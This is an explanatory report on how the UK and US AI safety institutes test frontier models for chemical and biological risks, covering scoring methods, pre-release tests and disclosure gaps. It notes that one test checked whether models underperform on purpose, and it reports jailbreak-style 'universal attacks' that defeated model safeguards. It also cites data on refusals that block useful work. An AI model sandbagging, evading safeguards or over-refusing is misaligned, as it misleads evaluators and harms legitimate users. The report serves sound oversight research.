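The term "judge" is +1 for the autograder and −1 for the human, and "model" is +1 for model A and −1 for model B. Suppose the human gives A an average of 5 and B an average of 4, while the autograder gives them 6 and 5. The overall average is 5, and both effects are 0.5. The autograder's average for A is then 5 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 6, and the human's average for B is 5 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 4. The gap between the judges and the gap between the models are each twice the corresponding effect, or one point. The researchers can report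 the gap between the models separately from the autograder's leniency.

If the autograder favoured only A, this formula would not fit, and the researchers would add a term for each combination of judge and model. They can include answer length in a similar way. The full method also allows for uneven steps in a marking scale, since moving from 4 to 5 may take a much bigger improvement than moving from 7 to 8. It produces a range of plausible values for each effect, which is useful when experts have marked only a few answers.

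In one demonstration, a standard measure of agreement between the judges fell below zero, which would normally suggest that their marks were useless. When Dubois and colleagues removed each judge's consistent leniency or strictness, agreement rose substantially. Most of the disagreement came from these consistent differences, which are much easier to correct than erratic marking. *Quantifying Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, a later account of the same approach, put more emphasis on correcting the measured biases.

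*Skewed Score* used only simulated data. It shows that the method can find biases built into that data, but it does not measure how biased AISI's chemistry and biology autograders are. The method also treats human marks as a form of ground truth, so it would miss any mistake the experts and the autograder shared. In December 2025, AISI still described checking its autograders as a significant focus of its work.

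### Repeats and error bars

Because a model's answers vary between attempts, AISI normally ran each task 10 times per model for the December 2025 report, and it ran the image-based questions 20 times. It then calculated each task's success rate and used the differences between tasks to work out the standard error, which indicates how uncertain the overall average is:

standard error = standard deviation of the task success rates ÷ √(number of tasks)

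Suppose a model's success rates on four tasks are 90, 70, 30 and 10 per cent. The average is 50 per cent, with a standard deviation of about 37 points and a standard error of 37 ÷ √4, or about 18 points. Running each task 100 times would barely change this, because most of the uncertainty comes from having only four tasks. AISI had developed only "a handful" of long-form tasks by December 2024, and it warned in the later report against reading much into small differences.

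The formula treats every task as independent, but tasks on the same subject may be easy or hard for the same reason. AISI's *HiBayES*, a statistical method released in May 2025, accounts for this by modelling repeats within questions and questions within subjects. AISI developed it partly because a single complex task can cost hundreds of dollars to run, which limits the number of tests. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compared four methods and found that those that ignored the grouping could show false differences between models. Both works used public benchmarks or general agent tests. The December 2025 report still used the simpler formula by default.

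Neither approach to error bars removes the autograder's bias. If an autograder scores every task one point too high, adding tasks will narrow the error bars, but the average will still be one point too high.

### Why the true ceiling may be higher

AISI acknowledged in the December 2025 report that it may be underestimating the upper limit of what models can do, particularly in the hands of an adversary. It often cannot fine-tune a model (train it further on examples of the task), does not give models the maximum computing power to work through a problem, and does not always build custom software and prompts to help them use tools. A determined and well-funded group might do all of these things.

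In a cyber test, two weeks of work on one model's tools and instructions raised its performance by nearly 10 percentage points. The test did not measure this effect in biology, but plasmid design results could also be sensitive to such work because the task depends on tools. In mid-2026, AISI reported that raising the limits on computing power changed both the difficulty of the tasks that agents could solve and how fast the best models appeared to be improving. A model might also underperform on purpose. AISI searched more than 2,700 transcripts of past tests and found no model reasoning about doing so, although it cautioned that its monitors could have missed cases.

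AISI also warned that success in controlled tests may not carry over to real conditions.

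## Testing models before release, from late 2024

A government test is most useful before a model's release, while the developer can still fix a weak safeguard or delay the launch. Developers provide access voluntarily, so both AISI and its US counterpart rely on agreements with them.

### How the testers get access

CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, announced its first two agreements in August 2024, with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each company signed a memorandum of understanding under which the institute would receive that company's major new models before and after public release. The institute and the companies would also research how to measure and reduce risks. Nextgov's *OpenAI, Anthropic to collab with NIST on AI safety testing* (2024) reported that the institute would suggest safety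 improvements to the companies and work on its recommendations with its British counterpart.

Jackson (2024) pointed out in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* that the memoranda had no legal force. If a company withheld a model, the institute could complain but could not enforce the agreement in court. Somebody, presumably the developer, also has to decide which updates count as "major".

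Less is public about the UK arrangements. Companies had promised the 2023 taskforce early or priority access, and AISI inherited that promise. Anthropic has since referred to separate agreements with AISI and CAISI. Microsoft announced an agreement with AISI in May 2026, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI*. Developers have offered different kinds of access. According to *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, an online commentary on an earlier version of the Anthropic model of that name, Google DeepMind had let "external testing groups" turn its safety filters down or off. Testers without that option may spend much of a short access period getting past refusals.

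On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its first two agreements to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. Tom's Hardware concluded that every major US frontier developer now took part, but it left out Meta. Hale (2026) reported in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* that the White House was still urging Meta to submit its models seven weeks later.

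CAISI's announcement did not specify how long testers get with a model, and the two institutes described their 2024 access only as "limited". The clearest public figure comes from the executive order of June 2026, which lets developers give the government a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Earlier drafts reportedly allowed 90 days (Mondaq, *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*). But *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the framework completed in August tests hacking. Chemical and biological testers therefore cannot count on 30 days, which would be enough for question sets and long-form tasks but tight for a human uplift study.

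The announcement also did not cover what testers may publish. In 2024, the institutes gave the developer their findings before release and published a report afterwards. The US institute published its biology results both times while AISI withheld its own, so the two could make different choices about the same model. NIST did not say in its summaries whether the companies could ask for changes to the text.

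### Claude 3.5 Sonnet, November 2024

Anthropic released an upgraded version of its Claude 3.5 Sonnet model on 22 October 2024. The US and UK institutes (then US AISI and UK AISI) published a joint report on it on 19 November 2024. The report covered biology, cyber attacks, software development and safeguards, but included no chemistry tests.

Each institute ran its own tests, and the two discussed methods and interpretation. Only the US institute has published biology findings. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* noted that the UK AISI was not publishing its own "at this time".

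The US institute used LAB-Bench, a public benchmark of 1,967 multiple-choice questions about practical biological research. It preferred LAB-Bench to tests of textbook knowledge because models already matched experts on many of those tests. It ran five of the benchmark's eight question sets, a total of 1,166 questions.

| Question set | Questions | What the model must do |
|---|---|---|
| SeqQA | 600 | Interpret and manipulate DNA and protein sequences |
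| CloningScenarios | 33 | Work through multi-step procedures for joining and copying DNA |
| ProtocolQA | 108 | Understand laboratory instructions and fix problems with them |
| FigQA | 181 | Interpret figures from research papers |
| TableQA | 244 | Interpret tables from research papers |

The institute considered the first three sets the most relevant to biological risk because they resemble laboratory work. A ProtocolQA-style question might describe a yeast culture that failed to grow and offer four possible changes to the procedure.

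The human baseline came from PhD-level experts recruited by the benchmark's creators. These experts could decline a question by choosing "insufficient information", but the institute made the models answer every question. To compare the two, it gave the experts the score they would have got by guessing at random on the questions they declined. For example, an expert who answered 64 of 100 four-option questions correctly, got 16 wrong and declined 20 would be credited with 5 of those 20, for an adjusted score of 69 per cent. This probably understates what the expert could do, since someone who is unsure can often rule out an option or two. The adjustment may have made the models look slightly better by comparison.

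The experts had also been allowed to use software on SeqQA and CloningScenarios. The institute gave the models similar tools in a Python environment, with packages for handling sequences, simulating cloning and designing primers (short pieces of DNA that mark out a stretch to copy). Staff checked the logs of trial runs for common errors and adjusted the set-up before the full test.

Without these tools, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored significantly below the experts on every set except TableQA, where it roughly matched them. With the tools, its SeqQA score rose to slightly above the expert baseline and exceeded the comparison models' scores. The tools had no clear effect on its CloningScenarios score, which stayed well below the experts'.

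The institutes compared the new model with the previous Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, and two OpenAI models, o1-preview and GPT-4o. NIST summarised the new model's performance without tools as comparable to theirs. The older Sonnet and GPT-4o had been public for months, so a new model that did no better would add little to what people could already get. The institutes had tuned their tools mainly for the two Claude models. They accepted this because it made them less likely to miss a dangerous improvement, but it also means that a small lead for Claude could be an artefact of the set-up.

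In another run without tools, the institute let the models decline questions too. The models generally answered fewer questions than the experts did and got a smaller share of those right. Declining questions when unsure should raise a model's accuracy on the rest, so the result suggests that these models were less knowledgeable than the experts and also poor at identifying which questions they could answer correctly.

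The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, argued in *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails* that the biology and safeguard results together raised "alarming questions about the state of AI safety". The safeguard results support some of that alarm, since both institutes got past the versions they tested. The biology results support it less well, because the model beat the experts on only one of five sets, by a small margin and with specialised software. They are better evidence that testers will underestimate a model if they test it without tools its users could easily obtain.

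### OpenAI's o1, December 2024

OpenAI released o1 on 5 December 2024, and the second joint report (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) followed on 18 December. Like the first, it covered biology, cyber attacks and software development, but it left out safeguards, which the first had included. AISI again withheld its biology findings.

In NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, the US institute credited experts from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security with helping on biology but did not describe their role. On the cyber tests, experts from other agencies read transcripts of the model's attempts and judged how realistic the tasks were.

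The institutes received an early version of o1 without all the safeguards planned for the public release. This version had trouble using tools and formatting its output. Staff changed their prompts and added simple ways for the model to recover from errors, but warned that a version better suited to tool use might score higher on many of the tests.

The US institute ran the same five LAB-Bench sets and compared o1 with o1-preview, GPT-4o and both versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It found o1 generally comparable to the best of them. Tools improved o1's SeqQA score significantly, bringing it close to the expert level, but made only a marginal difference on CloningScenarios.

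| Question set | Claude 3.5 Sonnet against experts | o1 against experts |
|---|---|---|
| SeqQA, with tools | Slightly better | Weaker, but close |
| CloningScenarios, with tools | Significantly weaker | Weaker, but level when it answered 20 times |
| ProtocolQA | Significantly weaker | Weaker |
| FigQA | Significantly weaker | Weaker |
| TableQA | Similar | Similar |

For the CloningScenarios result that matched the experts, the institute ran o1 on each question 20 times and took its most frequent answer. Voting helps when a model chooses the correct answer more often than any single wrong one. If it chose the correct option 8 times out of 20 and each of three wrong options 4 times, a single attempt would succeed 40 per cent of the time, but the vote would pick the correct answer. A user could do the same, at 20 times the cost of asking once. The institute did not try this on SeqQA because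 running 600 questions 20 times would have been too expensive.

The CloningScenarios results are also less certain because the set has only 33 questions. If a model gets half of them right, the standard error is about 9 percentage points, compared with about 2 points for the 600 questions in SeqQA. A model rated "about human expert level" on 33 questions could therefore be considerably better or worse than the experts.

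The US institute also checked whether the multiple-choice format was helping the models. It removed the answer options from five types of SeqQA question, with 40 questions in each. Scores for o1 and most of the comparison models fell, except on a task that involved counting the pieces produced when an enzyme cuts a strand of DNA. Staff thought the options helped less there because a model either finds the cutting sites or does not.

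Many of o1's wrong answers in the open format were off by one. For example, it gave the length of a copied DNA fragment as 380 units when the answer was 379. A multiple-choice test would probably have hidden this mistake, because the model would have picked the option nearest to 380. An error of one unit may not matter in a rough estimate of a fragment's size, but it can ruin a design that depends on the position of each unit. The open-format scores show that the models were less precise than their multiple-choice results suggested, but they don't measure how often this would make an experiment fail.

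Both reports showed the LAB-Bench scores in bar charts and described them in words, with no table of exact percentages, which makes the biology findings harder to compare with later work. The reports were more specific about cyber tests, in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 32.5 per cent of one set of public challenges and o1 solved 45 per cent.

The institutes called the findings preliminary and told readers not to treat them as a judgement on whether either model was safe to release. They had spent much less on each task than a human expert would have cost, so more attempts or better software might have produced higher scores. The US institute's biology tests of Sonnet covered only practical research tasks, not clearly dangerous subjects such as biological weapons. It recommended laboratory uplift studies as better evidence of real effects. In the o1 report, it was still uncertain how the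 model's biological capabilities might translate into real-world risk.

Both models are nearly two years old, so these results are now historical. The reports are still useful because they name the benchmark, the software and the scoring rules, which would let anyone repeat the tests on a newer model.

### What developers disclosed afterwards

After December 2024, shorter accounts by the developers replaced joint public reports on biology. These accounts often appeared in system cards, the documents that companies publish alongside new models. The biology tests published in 2024 had measured what models could do, while the better-documented government work of 2025 tested their safeguards.

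OpenAI stated that AISI began testing the company's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025, including those in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a user's behalf, and the later GPT-5. OpenAI described this as continuing work that was not tied to any one launch. This is more useful than a single test before launch, which would soon be out of date because OpenAI can change a safeguard after release.

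Both AISI and CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, according to Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent*. AISI found seven "universal attacks", methods that work across many harmful requests, and OpenAI patched all seven before release. Here the public record links a government finding to a specific change in a product's safeguards.

*ChatGPT Agent*, an analysis by the website AI Lab Watch, questioned how much the repairs had achieved. It said OpenAI had reported that the model's training prevented bad outputs for 88 per cent of inputs on one test set and 97 per cent on another. A separate monitor caught 84 per cent on a third. If the two layers failed independently, and the 88 and 84 per cent figures applied to the same requests, about 2 per cent of harmful requests would get through both (0.12 × 0.16). But attackers look for the few requests that work and reuse them,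 rather than sending a random sample. AI Lab Watch concluded that it was unclear how hard it would be to find new weaknesses once OpenAI had fixed the known ones.

Fixes for seven attacks are evidence that the system's safeguards improved, but only a new round of attacks on the repaired system could show whether an eighth would work. In December 2025, AISI reported that it had defeated the safeguards of every system it had tested, although the effort needed to do so for biological misuse had risen.

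OpenAI's system card for the model, *GPT-5*, says that the company treated the reasoning version as "High" capability in biology and chemistry as a precaution, which activated extra safeguards under its own risk framework. It did so without "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. A government test could influence such a decision without proving that the model could give this help, but it is hard for an outsider to tell how much influence it had.

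Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* similarly describes how both institutes tested several versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, a system for detecting and blocking jailbreaks. The tests took place before deployment, on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic said the findings helped it strengthen its defences.

Other disclosures are much less detailed. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* says the company was "continuing to partner closely" with CAISI and AISI. The statement doesn't specify which tests the institutes ran or what they found.

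CAISI announced in May 2026 that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some on unreleased advanced models. It did not list the models or break the total down by subject, so it is unknown how many included chemistry or biology.

### Who decides what the public learns

This arrangement gives developers considerable control over what outsiders know, because a company that reports a government test in its own system card can choose which findings to include and how to describe them. It has an obvious reason to publish a weakness it has fixed, since this makes both the company and the testers look diligent, but less reason to publish one it could not fix. Suppose testers found serious weaknesses in ten models and the developers fixed seven. If system cards reported only those seven, it would look to readers as though developers had fixed every serious weakness the testers found.

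There is no public evidence that OpenAI or Anthropic has concealed a chemical or biological finding in this way, but the public record would look much the same if one had.

The case for accepting this is that access depends on confidentiality. A leak could reveal a company's plans to its competitors or give attackers a working jailbreak. If developers expected testers to publish everything, they might offer less access or none, and the government would then know less as well. CAISI has also looked for technical ways to ease the problem, and in March 2026 it began working with OpenMined, a non-profit organisation, on methods of evaluating AI systems while keeping data confidential (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*).

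This is a good reason to withhold attack methods, hazardous questions and details of unreleased models, but a weaker reason to withhold basic facts once a model is public, such as whether the institutes tested it on chemistry, how many days they had, and whether the developer changed anything afterwards. The two 2024 reports show that developers and governments could agree to publish a good deal within weeks of a model's release. But those reports were easier to publish than most later work would be, because the US institute had used a public benchmark with no weapons questions. As tests come closer to real weapons risks, both the public interest in the results and the danger of releasing them increase.

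Governments share responsibility with developers for the gaps in disclosure, because they also choose what to publish. AISI withheld its 2024 biology results, while its American partner published. The White House also kept its testing framework unpublished, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The institutes could partly remedy this by publishing a short standard notice after each release, listing the subjects tested, the length of access and whether the developer made changes. The notice would reveal no dangerous details, and developers would no longer be the only ones deciding whether the public heard about a test.

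## The US team, from 2024 to its renaming in 2026

On 4 October 2024, about six weeks before it published any biology results, the US AI Safety Institute began asking outsiders how to test chemical and biological AI models. Its public request for information, NIST's *Safety Considerations for Chemical and/or Biological AI Models* (2024), was open for replies until 3 December.

The institute's two joint reports with AISI that year covered general language models, while the request concerned specialised models that analyse, predict or generate chemical and biological sequences, structures or functions. Examples in the request included protein-design tools, software for designing viral vectors (modified viruses that carry genes into cells), programs that assemble genomes, and automated laboratory platforms.

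### What the institute asked

The questions covered five subjects:

- How to assess dual-use capabilities, including whether methods made for other AI models would work on specialised ones, and whether one test could serve many types of model.
- How to reduce misuse, for example by managing training data or securing a model's weights, and which datasets would make a model more dangerous if somebody trained it further.
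- What risks arise when models work together, such as a chatbot that operates a design tool, or several models that run an automated laboratory without human help.
- How these models might strengthen or weaken existing defences, such as the screening of orders for made-to-order DNA.
- What research is most urgent, and what national AI safety institutes could contribute.

A model built for legitimate work is especially difficult to evaluate if it "may output potentially harmful designs". Evaluators can compare a chatbot's answer with an expert's, but they have no known correct answer for a molecule that nobody has made before. If a model designs 100 enzymes to remove grass stains, for example, other software can predict which of them will work, but the only sure check is to make them and test them on stained clothes. The equivalent check for a toxin would mean making it and testing whether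 it causes harm, which nobody would want to do.

NIST said it would post the replies online without redaction and told people to leave out anything confidential. The institute could collect published methods and policy advice this way, but it needed other government agencies for secret knowledge about weapons.

### Borrowing expertise through TRAINS

President Biden's national security memorandum of 24 October 2024 divided the testing among several departments. According to FedScoop's *AI national security memo aims to avoid U.S. ‘squandering’ its lead*, the institute became the official contact for companies and had 180 days to pursue voluntary tests of at least two frontier models. The Department of Energy had to develop rapid tests for nuclear and radiological threats.

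The institute shared the work on biology with the Department of Energy and the Department of Homeland Security. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's (2024) summary of the relevant clause, the three had 210 days to draw up a roadmap for classified tests of whether AI models could create or worsen deliberate biological threats. They had to consult the Department of Defense and decide the scope, scale and priority of the tests.

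The roadmap also had to include safeguards so that nobody would mistake the tests for "offensive capability development". When a government asks a model to design a dangerous pathogen to test whether it can, this looks like weapons research from the outside, and the Biological Weapons Convention forbids countries to develop biological weapons.

The 210-day deadline fell on 22 May 2025, four months into President Trump's second term. The agencies were to send the roadmap to the national security adviser, so they could have finished or dropped it without the public knowing.

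The institute set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce on 20 November 2024, to put the memorandum's approach into practice. It chaired the group. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* listed the founding members:

| Department | Parts that NIST named |
|---|---|
| Defense | Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office; National Security Agency |
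| Energy | Ten national laboratories |
| Homeland Security | Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency |
| Health and Human Services | National Institutes of Health |

Members of the TRAINS taskforce agreed to contribute expertise, equipment and other resources, to develop new tests together, and to carry out joint risk assessments and red-teaming. The subjects included chemical and biological security, nuclear and radiological security, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and conventional weapons. By May 2026 the taskforce had participants from more than ten agencies. CAISI said that month that evaluators from across government could take part in its tests and that they regularly gave feedback through the taskforce.

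The clearest public example of the arrangement being used for biology is when Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health helped the institute test OpenAI's o1. The institute published the results four weeks after TRAINS began.

AISI put more effort into hiring its own specialists. No US official appears to have explained the difference, but there are some likely reasons. Other parts of the US government already had the people and secure facilities the work required, and NIST is a civilian measurement agency with no history of weapons work on that scale. The memorandum also required the US institute to share the job, and the institute had much less money than its British counterpart. The two differ only in degree, since AISI also works with defence scientists and CAISI later advertised for a biologist of its own.

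Borrowing experts is a cheap way for a small office to get knowledge it could never build up alone, but the office cannot control whether its partners keep those experts. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in August that the administration had broken up the parts of Homeland Security and of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence responsible for biological threats, as part of wider reorganisations. The administration had also closed a health security unit at the National Security Council and removed everyone from the White House pandemic office, which it revived when Ebola spread in Africa that spring. The article did not link these units to TRAINS, but Homeland Security was a founding member and one of the three bodies responsible for the biological roadmap, so CAISI may now have fewer specialists to call on.

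### CAISI and the AI Action Plan

The institute became CAISI in June 2025 and kept most of its biological remit after the change of administration. The White House published its AI Action Plan the following month. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan*, CAISI is to lead evaluations of frontier AI for national security risks, in partnership with developers and in collaboration with agencies that have expertise in biological risks. The guide notes that Biden's memorandum had contained a similar provision.

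This was one of seventeen "taskings" that NIST counts for CAISI in the plan. They include national security evaluations, measurement science, voluntary standards, security research, coordination between agencies and analysis of international competition. NIST said in September 2026 that all seventeen still applied.

Other parts of government have since taken on overlapping duties. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reported in July that the White House science office would convene a group of agencies to monitor developments where AI and biology meet, including research done entirely on computers. The accompanying policy ends federal funding for certain high-risk biological research but does not prohibit the use of AI in hazardous biological projects, so the group's role is to monitor the field without restricting it.

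### Hiring a biologist with a top-level clearance

CAISI advertised for a biologist to design and run evaluations of language models for its "chemical-biological security team". A recruitment website's copy of the NIST advertisement is undated, but it uses the name CAISI, so the advertisement dates from between June 2025 and September 2026.

The successful applicant would spend much of the job working with other organisations. Besides running tests, the biologist would:

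- coordinate methods with other agencies and share findings with them;
- build a network of scientists and security officials to help define which capabilities matter and how to measure them;
- represent the team in interagency working groups and in meetings with companies and universities;
- advise CAISI's leaders on new benefits and risks where AI and biotechnology meet.

These duties fit the TRAINS model. CAISI wanted someone who could run a test and persuade people in other departments to contribute to it.

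NIST offered the job at two grades. Applicants for the lower grade needed a year's experience of applying biology or a related subject to chemical and biological security evaluations of AI, such as writing questions or marking rubrics, or judging a model's answers. Applicants for the higher grade needed to have led such work independently. The academic requirement was looser, as NIST asked only for a degree in biology, chemistry, agriculture or a related subject, not a doctorate.

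The clearance requirement was the greater obstacle. Applicants already had to hold a current Top Secret/Sensitive Compartmented Information (TS/SCI) clearance because the job required "immediate access to classified intelligence". Sensitive Compartmented Information is intelligence that only people approved for that particular material may see. NIST also requires every CAISI employee to be a US citizen.

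Hardly anyone could have met all these conditions. Testing AI models for chemical and biological risks was a new occupation, and many of those who had done it worked for AI companies, universities or non-profit organisations, where few staff hold a clearance. People with clearances tend to come from the armed forces, intelligence agencies, national laboratories and defence contractors, and most have never evaluated a language model. CAISI could have hired an expert without a clearance and waited for the background checks, but these can take many months. Requiring a current clearance excluded most candidates, but it meant that the person hired could start classified work at once.

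The requirement is also good evidence that CAISI's chemical and biological staff receive classified intelligence, even though the centre's mandate is to lead unclassified evaluations. It does not show how they use it. They might use it to write test questions, to interpret scores, or only to attend meetings where agencies discuss secret material.

### The Chem/Bio team

The first activity listed for the team on NIST's careers page is evaluating "computational chemical and biological capabilities, including biomolecular prediction and design". Prediction means working out a molecule's shape or behaviour from its sequence, and design means proposing a new molecule for a particular job. The institute asked about these capabilities in October 2024, so the subject has stayed on its agenda for two years.

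The team also builds benchmarks for the "performance and utility" of chemical and biological models. Utility is broader than danger, so a benchmark for it could interest a drug company as much as a security official. This suits the centre, which is part of the Department of Commerce and works on industry standards as well as threats.

NIST does not list wet-lab experiments or human uplift studies among the team's activities, although the US institute recommended laboratory uplift studies in its 2024 report on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The list is short and general, so it could omit such studies, or CAISI could leave them to its partners. Another team, Applied Systems, runs uplift studies, but NIST describes them as measuring productivity.

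The Frontier Assessment and Chem/Bio teams probably share responsibility for a single test. The Frontier Assessment team works with companies on pre-release evaluations and assesses foreign models, while the Chem/Bio team supplies the subject knowledge. NIST calls all the teams "small" but does not give their sizes.

On 30 September 2026, the careers page listed the Chem/Bio team as not hiring. It listed the other five teams the same way, so this is not evidence that CAISI had lost interest in chemistry and biology. NIST did not give a reason, which could have been a lack of money, the reorganisation that month or the absence of a permanent director. It is unclear whether anyone ever filled the biologist's post.

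### Money and leadership

CAISI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's annual budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, an Associated Press report carried by ABC News (November 2026). The British budget is therefore around $80 million.

If CAISI divided its money equally among its six teams, the Chem/Bio team would have about $1.7 million a year for salaries, computing and outside experts. The actual split is not public, but under any plausible split the team could not afford many human uplift studies and would have to rely on other agencies or companies for laboratory work.

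The centre has also lacked stable leadership. In April 2026 a former Anthropic researcher became director, and the White House asked him to resign within days. Some officials thought this resulted from the administration's feud with Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Chris Fall was director when CAISI announced its agreements with three more companies in May, but he resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has since also served as acting director.

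At least one of the people who built up the biological work has also left. Stephanie Guerra, a biologist who had worked on biosecurity at the White House, was the named contact for the 2024 request for information. In *Biosecurity in the AI Era*, an October 2026 podcast from the research organisation RAND, she said that at NIST she had "built out the federal government's capacity to evaluate AI models for national security vulnerabilities". She now works on AI and biology at RAND. A small team is vulnerable to such departures, especially when replacements must already hold a clearance.

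OpenAI, whose products CAISI tests, has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. Hindustan Times cited AI analysts who thought the process in the June order could affect companies' release plans if the companies worried that national security officials would slow deployment. OpenAI may therefore have had a commercial reason to prefer the civilian body it already knew.

### What CAISI has published on chemistry and biology

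Very little about the US team's work is public. The most detailed results from the US institute are still the LAB-Bench scores in the two joint reports of 2024, published before the institute was called CAISI. The scores came from multiple-choice questions about ordinary biological research, none of which covered chemistry or weapons.

CAISI's assessments of Chinese models are another possible source. They could be valuable because many of these models have open weights, and CAISI does not need to protect a partner's confidential information when it writes about them. But the Frontier Assessment team, which covers general capability and its consequences for national security, is responsible for comparing foreign and American systems. A report on a Chinese model therefore does not necessarily include a separate chemical or biological test.

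The fullest recent publication is DualChem, a chemistry benchmark released in late October 2026 by Scale AI, a company that builds tests and training data for AI developers. Scale developed it with CAISI under a research agreement the two had announced in February 2025, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Scale ran the tests and reported the results, so the findings are the company's, not the government's.

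DualChem has 600 questions on subjects that include molecular design and synthesis procedures. Experts selected the questions, evaluators with PhD-level knowledge reviewed them, and Scale kept them private. The questions are ambiguous because a chemist might ask them for good or bad reasons, whereas earlier benchmarks had concentrated on openly harmful requests.

Scale tested about 30 frontier models. A typical model answered about 50 per cent of the questions correctly, and the best about 67 per cent. FedScoop did not report a score for human chemists, so it is hard to say how impressive or worrying 67 per cent is.

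Scale's research lead, Madhu Sehwag, said the researchers wanted to know how much uplift a novice could get from a model. DualChem cannot measure this directly because it, like AISI's May 2024 question set, did not include people working with a model.

The results on safeguards are more informative. Models often assessed the severity of a question's dual-use risk differently than experts did. Even when a model identified a question as potentially dual-use, it usually answered.

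Answering can be the right choice, since most people who ask about chemistry don't intend to hurt anyone. It is more worrying that the balance of risk and benefit seemed to make no difference to whether models refused. Suppose 100 questions carry a high risk and little benefit, and another 100 carry a low risk and a large benefit. It might be sensible for a model to refuse 80 of the first 100 and 5 of the second. Sehwag described a pattern closer to refusing 20 of each, which would block useful work without stopping most of the dangerous requests.

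Scale's head of policy, Max Fenkell, said that the company asked which national security subject to start with and the government chose chemistry. Many biosecurity specialists would have started elsewhere. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security put pandemic-level risks at the top of its list for the government's limited biosecurity resources, and a chemical weapon cannot cause a pandemic. CAISI may have chosen chemistry because existing tests covered it less well, as its own LAB-Bench results did not cover it at all. It may also have considered chemistry questions safer to share with a company, but neither explanation is confirmed.

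### Why there is so little

In June 2026, White House officials, including the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while the administration implemented that month's executive order, according to Wall Street Journal sources cited by the Hindustan Times. White House officials had already told CAISI to take down its May announcement of new agreements. The centre continued to test models and work with other agencies.

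Officials described the halt as temporary, but it has lasted for months. They completed the framework for testing hacking capabilities in August, the same month that members of Congress began asking why CAISI's reports had stopped. In November, ABC News was still reporting that the centre had stopped publishing its research.

CAISI still publishes some work. On 16 October, it and two security agencies issued ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which AI agents exceed their instructions during training or testing, as The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reported. DualChem appeared later that month. The restriction seems to apply to the government's own judgements about particular models, which would include chemical and biological scores.

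The instruction cannot explain why CAISI did not publish chemical and biological results between June 2025 and June 2026, when it was free to publish assessments. The need for secrecy is a more likely reason. Results on real weapons risks could help an attacker choose a model, and any that drew on classified intelligence would be classified too. But AISI faced the same danger and still published overall chemical and biological results in December 2025.

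The lack of money and staff probably also mattered. Turning a private assessment into a public report takes time, because somebody has to remove hazardous details and agree the text with other agencies. A small team would reasonably put officials' requests first. Cybersecurity also dominated the government's attention in 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos proved capable of carrying out cyberattacks.

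It is also possible that CAISI did few chemical and biological tests itself and left most of them to its TRAINS partners. The biologist's advertisement and the careers page suggest that it did some, but they do not show how much. Outsiders cannot tell whether the team was busy but not allowed to publish or had little to report.

### The White House takes a closer interest

In autumn 2026 officials asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office, according to two former officials who spoke anonymously to the Associated Press. Critics fear that political appointees could alter or suppress findings, including those on biological weapons, to please the technology industry. Others think the connection could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions.

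A team that briefs the White House directly is more likely to influence a decision about a dangerous model, but if it also stops publishing, nobody outside government can tell whether officials acted on its advice. That weakens one of the main arguments for independent testing.

President Trump has also created a Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to coordinate federal AI policy. Its charter lists concerns including biosecurity threats and risks to energy, agriculture, transport and the water supply, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Its vice-chairs come from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the government's personnel office. The newspaper's partial list of members and partner agencies did not mention the Department of Commerce or CAISI.

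At its first meeting, in October, the group agreed to address biosecurity and to commission a report on AI risks from the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology. It also planned a system for AI laboratories to warn the government about breaches and jailbreaks, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. The charter reportedly raises the possibility of making these warnings compulsory. Officials would then receive information about failed safeguards that CAISI can now get only from its own tests or from companies that volunteer it.

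The group has 120 days to report to the president, so its deadline is in early 2027. The White House mentioned no new laws or rules in its account of the first meeting, and the published descriptions of the group's work do not specify who would carry out any chemical or biological tests it might want.

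## Recruiting specialists and working with defence scientists in the UK, 2023 to 2026

The AI Security Institute (AISI) had the money to hire specialists whom CAISI had to borrow from other departments. AISI's job advertisement *Workstream Lead, Chem-Bio*, online in May 2026, described a team of "around 20 people". The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that the whole institute had roughly 100 employees that month. If both figures are right, about a fifth of the staff worked on chemistry and biology.

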